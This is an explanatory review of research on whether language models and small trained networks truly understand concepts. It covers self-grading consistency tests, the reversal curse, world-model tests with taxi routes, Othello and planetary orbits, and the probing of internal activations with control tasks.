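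The failures varied too much between subjects to have a single cause. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when generating examples of psychological biases, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every time at generating examples in game theory. One game-theory task was to fill a three-by-three table with players' payoffs so that no number was repeated and a set number of outcomes were Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. A student who understands Pareto optimality could easily get this wrong on the first attempt.

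Classifying biases was also difficult because the models had to decide whether posts from a Reddit forum called "AmIOverreacting" showed biases such as catastrophizing, and the right answer was the one that at least two of three psychologists had given. Mancoridis and colleagues relied on examples of mistakes that they thought someone who understood the concept would not make, and did not give the questions to ordinary people for comparison.

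They also tested whether a longer exam, which required correct classifications as well as a definition, would be a better keystone. Models that passed it were only slightly more likely to answer ten more questions correctly. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard. A model that is right 72.5% of the time, the average here, would meet it on about 4% of attempts, and one that is right 95% of the time would meet it on only 60%.

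### Models that grade their own answers

A model with a wrong but stable idea of a haiku should still give consistent answers about haikus. To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own answers and asked whether each one was an example of the concept. On average, the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time, which is doubled to give an incoherence score of 0.22. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, but the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so no more than 2% of the time.

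A second test needed no human marking. When a model answered a question from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, correctly, the researchers had it write five related questions, answer them and then grade its own answers. Each grading has four possible outcomes:

| Model's answer | Model's grade | Counted as a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | No |
| Right | Incorrect | Yes, because the grade is wrong |
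| Wrong | Incorrect | Yes, because the answer is wrong |
| Wrong | Correct | No, although both are wrong |

In one case, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, then rejected its own answer. Every disagreement like this involves at least one mistake, and the mistakes in the last row are not counted, so the rate of disagreement is a lower bound on the rate of mistakes.

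The researchers also had each model add a subtle error to its answer and grade the result, so that a model that approved everything would do no better than chance. On average, the grade differed from the expected one 31% of the time. The researchers doubled this figure to get a potemkin rate of 0.62, but the doubling only adjusts for chance, so the lower bound is 31%.

The bound also covers mistakes of every kind, including slips in arithmetic, not just misunderstandings. The instructions required the model to accept an answer only if all the reasoning in it was correct, so even a small flaw in the explanation counted as a failure. This may be why o3-mini, which almost never contradicted itself on the first test, had a rate of 0.66 on this one.

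### Self-consistency in newer models

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran 12 tests of this kind on ten models, using 491 concepts from general, medical and financial benchmarks. They corrected for chance with the formula

(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The table gives the results for three of the models on three of the tests.

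| The model judges its own | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | All ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Non-example | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| List of examples | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

GPT-5 did much better on the first two tests than GPT-4o did in 2025. GPT-4o's incoherence score of 0.64 is equivalent to 0.36 on this scale, though the comparison is rough because the concepts were different. The newer models were weaker on other tests. In one, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, which is not clearly better than chance.

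The models did worst, averaging −0.08, at recognising that they had followed an instruction to give a right answer with an incomplete explanation. But the example in those instructions is faulty. The question is which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the supposedly incomplete explanation is that only 11 is not divisible by 2 or 3. That explanation is complete, because every non-prime number from 2 to 24 is divisible by 2 or 3. Some of the apparent failures may therefore come from confusing instructions.

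Mancoridis and Hitzig found that models with higher consistency scores repeated more of the mistakes that doctors had identified in medical conversations. The correlation covers only ten models and weakens substantially without the test of incomplete explanations. Still, a model can apply the same wrong idea when it writes an answer and when it checks one, and self-grading will then miss the mistake.

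### Generating and answering

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West and colleagues, 2023) compared what models could write with what questions they could answer. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then said that the story mentioned only one design. West and colleagues proposed that people almost always understand a kind of text before they can write it well, while models can learn to write it without understanding it.

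"The Generative AI Paradox" (West et al., 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks, such as summarising an article. In one version of each task the model wrote an answer, and in another it chose one from a list. On ten of the 13, at least one of the models did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a news article when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways, while people remained accurate.

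Choosing a summary is a stricter test than writing one, because many different summaries are acceptable but only one option on the list is right. The same difference applied to people, so their scores are a useful comparison. People also answered questions about text the models had written more accurately than the models did. West and colleagues assumed that people would do even better on questions about their own writing, but didn't test this.

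Later work found the opposite order for simple facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to confirm the cure before they could name it. At some points in training, they confirmed facts at well above chance but could produce almost none of them. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so it could not be used to tell when this gap opened or closed. Results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers fitted the same pattern.

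People can likewise recognise a name that they couldn't recall. Confirming a fact takes only a yes or a no, whereas choosing between long summaries requires comparing details that a writer could leave out. Models in general are therefore neither always better at judging answers than at producing them nor always worse. Davidson and colleagues also found a less familiar inconsistency, in which a model trained on a new answer to an old question gave the new answer but still confirmed both the old and the new.

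Some inconsistency arises because a model may be more likely to write an answer with common phrasing, even when it rates other answers as equally good. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) corrected for this in training and raised the correlation between what models generate and what they approve by up to 27 percentage points over the best earlier method.

Models can also explain a procedure correctly but fail to carry it out. According to *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 correctly explained how to compare decimals but said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested models on problems about competition between sellers. GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy in roughly 30% of cases but carried it out in only one of 135. GPT-5-mini did better, and in one of the five test conditions it described and carried out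 the right strategy equally often, in 25.9% of cases.

### The reversal curse

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often can't do this. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". The model named the right person 96.7% of the time when given the description, but gave the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For facts it had learned with the name first, the model was given the description and assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

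GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Training models not to reveal personal information may have lowered the second figure, although base models had the same difficulty.

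Models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so the failure is in retrieving what they learned in training rather than in grasping that "A is B" implies "B is A". People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards, but Berglund and colleagues knew of no human effect as extreme as a fall in accuracy from 96.7% to 0.1%.

One explanation is that next-token prediction trains a model in only one direction. A model that reads the sentence about *Abyssal Melodies* learns to predict "Uriah Hawthorne" from the title, but never has to predict the title from the name. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that training in one direction leaves the connections needed for the other direction at zero. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026)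 also points to left-to-right training.

Changing how models are trained helps them with reversal. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learned partly by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and the models became much better at reversal.

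Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that ordinary training still left a newer model, Gemma 3 4B, near 0%. Training it to fill in hidden words raised its score to 45% on facts about invented celebrities. But its internal activity for a fact and its reverse was no more closely related than for two unrelated facts. The model seemed to have stored the fact and its reverse separately, though the method could have missed a more complicated link. On a model-based account, this is a reason not to treat correct answers in both directions as proof of a single, connected piece of knowledge.

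### Missing concepts and unreliable use

A model that contradicts itself may lack the concept, or it may have the concept and apply it unreliably, as people do when they are careless. Psychologists would call the second a failure of performance and not of competence. A short calculation shows how hard it is to tell the two apart from the incoherence scores alone. Suppose a model has the right concept but makes a random slip with probability e whenever it writes an example or judges one. It contradicts itself when exactly one of the two steps goes wrong, which has a probability of

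2e(1 − e)

When e is 6%, this comes to about 11%, the average that Mancoridis and colleagues found. A model that has mastered the concept of a haiku but slips about once in 17 attempts could therefore have produced the average score. GPT-4o's 32% would require a slip rate of 20%, which is high for a model that has supposedly mastered a concept. In game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself 52% of the time, about as often as if it had flipped a coin, so occasional slips don't plausibly explain that result.

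The later study provides some evidence that the contradictions are not random slips. Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 of their tests five times each, and on average 92% of the runs agreed with the most common result for that test. If each result had been a coin flip, the average would have been about 69%. Most of the contradictions therefore probably recur, which suggests that something about the particular question causes them. The cause could be a misunderstanding, or it could be a task the question involves, such as checking a payoff table or deciding how complete an explanation must be.

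A misunderstanding should also produce a pattern of mistakes. If a model accepts any three lines totaling 17 syllables as a haiku, it should accept poems with lines of 7, 5 and 5 or 6, 6 and 5 syllables and reject one with 5, 8 and 5. A researcher could infer the wrong rule from a few mistakes and test whether it predicts the next ones. Researchers used a similar approach when they changed the facts of false-belief stories to find out what models were relying on. If letting the model reason at length removes the mistakes, it probably had the concept but couldn't apply it in a single step. The low incoherence scores of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 suggest this, although DeepSeek-R1 still failed about half of the editing tasks.

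*Agentic Large Language Models* warns against holding models to standards that people wouldn't meet, an error related to what the primatologist Frans de Waal calls "anthropodenial" in the study of animals. Many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but would struggle to write one in iambic pentameter. To show that the models' failures are unlike human ones, researchers would have to give the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly. Until then, the potemkin results are good evidence that these models can define a concept correctly and still misuse it, but much weaker evidence that they lack the concepts.

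## Testing from outputs whether a model has learned how its world works

It is hard to tell why a chatbot misuses a concept that it has defined correctly, partly because nobody can list every fact about haikus or cognitive biases. Some researchers therefore use small worlds whose rules they know completely, such as a board game, a street map or a planet's orbit. They train a network on sequences from one of these worlds and use its outputs to test whether it has learned the rules.

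### Legal moves as evidence

Legal next moves are weak evidence that a network has learned how a game works, although checking for them is the obvious test. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why with a variant of Connect Four. Two players take turns dropping discs into a board with seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row, so the only illegal move is to choose a full column.

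Imagine a program that ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns at random. If the board has 1,000 rows, a column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, which makes 1,001 possible heights. The share of boards with no full column is

(1000/1001)^7 ≈ 0.993

Every move is legal on all of these boards, so the program makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions with no information about where the discs are.

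Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has learned the rules completely if it gets the full set of legal next moves right in every position. But a model that is right nearly every time may still be far from learning them, because two different boards can allow the same moves for many turns, until a column fills up on one of them.

### Compression and distinction

The remedy is to test longer continuations. Vafa and colleagues treat the world as a finite automaton, a system with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In the disc game, the state is the number of discs in each column. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, exactly the same continuations must be legal after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation must be legal after only one of them. The second fact comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem of the 1950s and holds for any automaton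 without redundant states.

A simple example is a corridor of four rooms, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. Each move goes one room left (L) or right (R), so L is illegal in room 1 and R is illegal in room 4. Every sequence of moves starts in room 1. A model called Blind allows both moves in every room, and a model called Forgetful counts moves to the right but not to the left. The table shows whether each model would allow two more moves to the right.

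| Moves so far | Actual room | Correct answer | Blind | Forgetful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RRL | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| RR | 3 | No | Yes | No |

Rooms 2 and 3 both allow L and R, so a test of the next move alone can't tell them apart, but a test of two moves to the right can.

The compression measure checks whether a model treats sequences alike when they reach the same state. Blind passes for R and RRL, which both lead to room 2, but Forgetful fails. The distinction measure checks whether a model separates sequences that reach different states. Blind fails for R and RR, while Forgetful gives the right answers in the table. A model has to do well on both measures, because Blind would get a perfect compression score by treating all sequences alike.

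Distinction has two scores. Recall is the share of the real differences between two states that the model picks up, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. In this example, both scores count continuations of up to four moves, leaving out any that only extend a shorter one. Three of these are legal from room 2 but not from room 3: RR, LRRR and RLRR. Forgetful picks up only RR, so its recall is 1/3. It draws six differences in total, and only RR is real, so its precision is 1/6. LRR, for example, is legal from both rooms, but Forgetful allows it from room 2 and not from room 3.

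Real networks rarely give a move a probability of exactly 0, so Vafa and colleagues counted a move as allowed if its probability was above 1%. They also sampled continuations, because a long route has too many to check them all. To test compression, they generated 30 continuations of one sequence in a pair and checked whether the network allowed every move in them after the other sequence. If it rejected any move, the pair failed.

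### The taxi experiment

Vafa and colleagues then trained networks to predict the turns of taxi rides in Manhattan. They did not give the networks their street map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contained an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from the shortest routes between the endpoints of real rides, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from 91 million random walks through the streets.

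| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first network also did its intended task well, finding the shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of places it hadn't trained on, but its compression and distinction scores were poor. The same measures showed a difference between two Othello-playing networks that had seemed equally good at making legal moves.

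The researchers also drew the map implied by each network's directions. An algorithm traced 6,400 routes and added a new street only when no real street fit the route. Even for the random-walk network, the map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have needed flyovers to cross others. As a control, the researchers put random mistakes into correct routes at the same rate as the network's. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so random mistakes could not explain the errors in the network's map.

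The researchers measured the practical effect by forcing detours. They replaced some of a network's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. Without detours, 99% of the shortest-route network's rides were valid. Replacing 1% of its turns cut this to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. The random-walk network still produced valid rides 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced, and 74% of the time when three quarters were. It had been trained on many odd routes, and the shortest-route network only on efficient ones.

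A detour poses a simple version of what the philosopher James Woodward calls a "What if things had been different?" question. Chen and colleagues cite his view that understanding how a system works means being able to answer such questions. By that standard, the shortest-route network understood very little about Manhattan.

The compression scores need more caution. Thirty continuations of 70 moves contain 2,100 moves, so a network that wrongly rejected one move in 3,000 would fail about half of its pairs. The scores also depend on the choice of a 1% threshold. Lowering it to 0.01% raised the random-walk network's compression score to 0.79 and left both of its distinction scores at 0.97 or above. Lowering it to 0.0001% raised compression to 0.99 but cut distinction recall to 0.11. No threshold made the network perfect. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026)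 proposes a threshold-free test based on adversarial sequences.

### An accurate map and a lost taxi

In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas challenged the taxi study's main conclusion in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They argue that the random-walk network had learned a highly accurate map but sometimes lost track of where the taxi was on it. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a chosen property from a network's internal activity. For 99.6% of intersections, the probes could read the taxi's location with at least 90% accuracy. When the researchers edited the activity to place the taxi at a different intersection, the network usually chose the correct turn for the new location.

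Most of the illegal turns came on unusual trips. The trips used to draw the map had a median distance of 32 moves from origin to destination, compared with 9 in training. The network's routes also wandered, as those in training had, so the taxi was sometimes still at least 20 moves from its destination after 60 moves. Such positions made up 0.1% of those on ordinary rides but 5.4% of those on the test rides, and they accounted for 57% of the rides that went wrong. In these positions, the internal signal for the taxi's true location weakened, and signals for other intersections interfered with it. The network then chose a turn that would have been legal somewhere else.

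The compression test had the same problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The network had represented that intersection correctly after both routes in every pair, yet 94 pairs failed the test because the network lost track of its location during the long continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. Strengthening the location signal raised the network's overall compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, which supports this explanation, but many failures remained.

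Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only a small share of intersections in the other two networks, 13% in the shortest-route network and 17% in the one trained with traffic. These networks also completed almost none of the hardest detours. The output tests had therefore ranked the networks correctly, but they couldn't show whether the random-walk network had a bad map or had trouble using a good one. The difference matters on a model-based account of understanding, where a good map would count in the network's favor. It matters less on an ability-based account, because a network that has a good map but loses track of its position will still get lost.

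A different kind of training might help a network track its current state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that a standard language model can look back at any earlier token, so next-token prediction does not push it to maintain a compact record of the current state. They also trained the network to predict its own next internal state. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two random-walk networks of equal size, the one with this extra training goal had a clearer internal record of which streets connect. Its outputs were only slightly better, with compression of 0.56 rather than 0.52 and success on the hardest detours of 78.5% rather than 77.5%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) also uses the taxi measures to compare training methods.

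### The inductive bias probe

The taxi tests stay close to the task that the networks trained on. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) later tested how a network's earlier training affects the way it learns a new task. A few examples always fit many different rules, so any learner has to favour some rules over others. This preference is its inductive bias. A network that has learned how its world works should favour rules that depend on the state of that world.

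To apply the test to the corridor of four rooms, a researcher labels each room 0 or 1 at random. She takes the network that has learned to predict moves and trains it a little further on a few sequences, each paired with the label of the room where it ends. She then records the labels it predicts for other sequences, and repeats the whole procedure many times with new random labels. If the network relies on rooms, R and RRL should get the same label every time, because both end in room 2. R and RR end in different rooms, so their labels should differ in about half of the runs.

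This gives two scores:

- respecting state: how often two sequences that end in the same state get the same prediction
- distinguishing state: how often two sequences that end in different states get different predictions

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Despite its name, the inductive bias probe uses only the predictions the network makes after the extra training, not its internal activity.

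One of their worlds was a row of positions like the corridor. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa compares it to a frog that calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it jumps between lily pads. With five positions, a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, always predicted a legal move but scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An older type of network, the LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores were generally higher with fewer positions.

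The networks tended to confuse states that allow the same next moves, as rooms 2 and 3 do. Vafa and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks had learned only enough to predict the next token. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi network but think it is useful. If the network mistakes one intersection for another with the same exits, its next turn will still be legal, and it may recover its place before the mistake does any harm.

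### Planets and forces

The best-known experiment in the 2025 study tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's laws. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a 109-million-parameter network to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

In Newton's mechanics, the state of a solar system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. The researchers gave the network 100 small new tasks whose answers were simple functions of this state. It often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

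They then trained it to predict the force on a planet. Newton's law of gravitation gives this force as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. After training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly.

The researchers repeated the exercise with thousands of simulated systems. To see what law the predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Another made it proportional to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When the researchers replaced the network with a simple method that had access to the true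 state, the search recovered Newton's law all five times.

These strange formulas show that the network's predictions of force did not follow Newton's law or any other single law. The network had not necessarily stored the formulas as laws, because a search for a short formula will return one even if the predictions are erratic.

Vafa and colleagues compare the network to Kepler. Newton's laws made much the same predictions about orbits as Kepler's, but people could also apply Newton's laws to cannonballs, tides and spacecraft. In this comparison, a network that has only learned to continue orbits is like Kepler, and the new tasks test whether it has learned something more general, like Newton's laws.

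In the force experiment, a planet's orbit gives almost no information about the planet's own mass, because a light planet and a heavy one follow nearly the same path around a much heavier sun. Even perfect knowledge of Newton's laws would not be enough to work out the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. In the test on our own solar system, they rescaled the forces for each planet so that the planet's mass didn't matter, and the predictions were still poor. The predictions were also poor for pairs of bodies with similar masses.

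### How the network receives its data

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the failure to the format of the data. The 2025 experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 small intervals and gave each interval its own token. At the start of training, the network had no information about which intervals were close together, so it had to learn this from examples. It learned this only roughly, and in its internal representation a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A network that can't represent distances accurately is unlikely to be able to calculate a force that depends on distance.

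Liu and colleagues trained new networks on simpler orbits. They entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added random noise during training so that the networks would learn to handle their own small errors. They also varied how many past positions each network could use, then probed its internal activity. The table shows the probes' accuracy, measured as R², for two kinds of quantity.

| Past positions available | Shape of the orbit | Force |
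|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

Both networks were trained only to predict the planet's next position. A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue it, which is Kepler's approach. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, but a network can use them to estimate where the planet is and how fast it is moving, which Newton's approach requires.

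So a network can fail a test for Newton's laws and still have learned a general description of orbits. The inductive bias probe can reveal this only if the researcher also tests for Kepler's description, and Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires choosing a world model in advance. Liu and colleagues also found that the networks with longer memories, which had learned Kepler's description rather than Newton's, predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

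The newer experiment was easier in some ways. Each system had one planet, and every sun had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Liu and colleagues also used probes to find the forces inside their network, which doesn't show that the network would use those forces on a new task.

### Small networks and large general models

Unlike chatbots, the taxi and orbit networks never read an atlas or a physics textbook, and they could not write out their reasoning. Their failures show that a network can predict its training sequences almost perfectly without learning the rules in a form it can reuse, but a model trained on a large share of human writing may not have the same gap. The argument against judging a model by whether its moves are legal applies to models of any size, because it is about a weakness in the test itself.

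Some direct evidence exists about general models, though much of it is dated. Vafa and colleagues adapted their measures to a seating puzzle with three people and three seats, with clues such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it should have accepted and rejected the same further clues after both, but it did so in only 21% of cases. This figure makes GPT-4 look worse than it was, because the researchers tried up to five further clues per case and one inconsistency was enough to fail. A model that judged each clue correctly 84% of the time, with independent mistakes, would also score about 21%.

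The full inductive bias probe requires retraining a model about a hundred times, which outsiders can't do with closed models. Vafa and colleagues instead gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments, with the force at ten of them, and asked for the other values. Most of the predictions were poor, but the experiment covered only five solar systems and the prompt didn't say that the values were forces. All three models can state Newton's law when asked, so they may have failed to recognise that it applied. Like the potemkins, that would be a failure to use what they had learned, rather than a failure to learn the law.

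More recent work tests whether language models can keep track of a changing situation. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) proposes a chess-based test that needs only a model's outputs. *From Word to World* (2025) trained language models to predict what happens next in text-based environments, and the models kept a consistent picture of the situation over many steps. How well they did depended on how much of the environment their training covered, which fits the difference between the taxi networks trained on shortest routes and those trained on random walks.

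*Grid-Bench* (2026) tested six general models on small grid worlds that change through a series of events. The models had to give the complete final state, and any mistake made the answer wrong. All six could reproduce the starting state almost perfectly. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 95% of the time after one event but only 13% of the time after 64. A 3% chance of an uncorrected mistake at each event would be enough to produce that fall, so the model may have learned the rules but applied them unreliably. Every model also sometimes gave a correct state for a longer history after getting a shorter part of the same history wrong. These results are hard to explain if the models lacked the rules. They suggest that large models, like the random-walk taxi network, can lose track of the current state of a world whose rules they have largely learned.

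## Looking inside the model with probes and interventions

Two systems can give the same answers by different means, and on a model-based account of understanding, the means matter in themselves. Systems can also fail in the same way for different reasons. The random-walk taxi network got lost despite having an accurate map, but another network might get lost because it has no map. Researchers can look for these differences directly because they can record every number inside a neural network and change any of them.

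### How a probe works

When a network reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe learns to predict a chosen property of the text from those numbers. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers that a sentence mentions a politician. She runs several thousand sentences through the model and records the activations at one layer. She labels each recording "politician" or "no politician", trains the probe to predict the labels on most of the recordings, and tests it on the rest. The model stays the same throughout.

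The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

score = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe has learned, and b is a constant. The probe answers "yes" if the score is above zero. Suppose there are only two activations, the weights are 1.5 and −1, and the constant is −0.5. Activations of 2 and 1 give 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, a "yes", while activations of 0.5 and 1 give −0.75, a "no". A nonlinear probe is a small neural network of its own and can pick up more complicated patterns.

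High accuracy on the test sentences shows that the activations contain information related to the label, but that information may not be what the researcher had in mind. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* warns that a probe for politicians may really detect politics, or people in general, if the researcher chooses the comparison sentences carelessly. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a research workshop, describes a study in which probes distinguished types of reasoning inside language models with high accuracy, but did so by responding to the format of the tasks.

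### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also learn the property by itself. Activations usually preserve which word went in, so a flexible enough probe could memorise that "cat" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. It would then score well even on a network that had learned no grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, using 45 labels. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the same labels at random, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. No language model could have learned these labels from text, so a probe could get them right only by memorising words. They then defined

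selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large neural network does almost as well on meaningless labels. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, while the linear probe's 97.2% is better evidence. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but their selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that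 probes may be more accurate on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to read there.

Critics have questioned whether the control task is a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same label in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it very different from labelling parts of speech. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that would have looked the least selective of those compared, although the study's other tests indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how short a description of the labels can be, given the activations. Like the fair measure of compression, this penalises a probe for its complexity.

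Researchers still use control tasks, often designed to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. In the layers they focused on, all 50 real probes beat their controls. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes scored an average of 0.284 higher than the controls in a Llama model and 0.263 higher in a Qwen model.

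Even a selective probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing the activations so that the probe gives a different reading, then check whether the network's output changes to match.

### The Othello network

The best-known example of both methods uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip several discs, so knowing who played on a square isn't enough to tell who holds it now.

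Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as E3, and the network was not given the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. They then trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. When tested on the full range of games, this copy made illegal choices only 0.02% of the time, so it had not simply memorised sequences.

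Legal moves are weak evidence of a world model, so Li and colleagues trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, while nonlinear probes got 1.7% wrong at the best layer. On an untrained network with random weights, nonlinear probes got about 26% wrong. Even random weights preserve some information about the moves, so only the improvement from 26% to 1.7% depended on what the network had learned.

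They then edited the network's internal representation of the board. To turn a white disc on E6 black, for example, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read E6 as black. They repeated this at each later layer, because the network otherwise restored the white disc using information from earlier in the game. If the edited board had eight legal moves, they compared these with the network's eight most probable moves, counting an error for each illegal move among the network's eight and each legal move missing from them.

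The average was 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 when they did not edit the activations. Each illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means the list was perfect for at least 94% of the 1,000 boards. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the edit. This second result is especially strong because those positions could not have occurred in training.

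Li has compared the network to a crow that listens to two people calling out their Othello moves and starts calling out legal moves itself. The players find seeds under its perch, laid out like the discs on their board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. The layout of the seeds alone might be a coincidence, but the change in the crow's calls is hard to explain unless the crow uses the seeds.

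A probe can read the board state from a network that does not use it to choose moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) tested smaller Othello networks and found that a linear probe could read the board in a one-layer network, but editing that representation did not change the network's moves as expected. Editing did have the expected effect in a four-layer network, a difference that probes alone would not have revealed.

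### A simpler reading of the board

Finding the Othello board required a nonlinear probe, so the probe itself may have assembled the board from information in the network. A climate model contains jet streams in the sense that a complex enough program could find them in its numbers, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. The network may have contained the board only in this sense.

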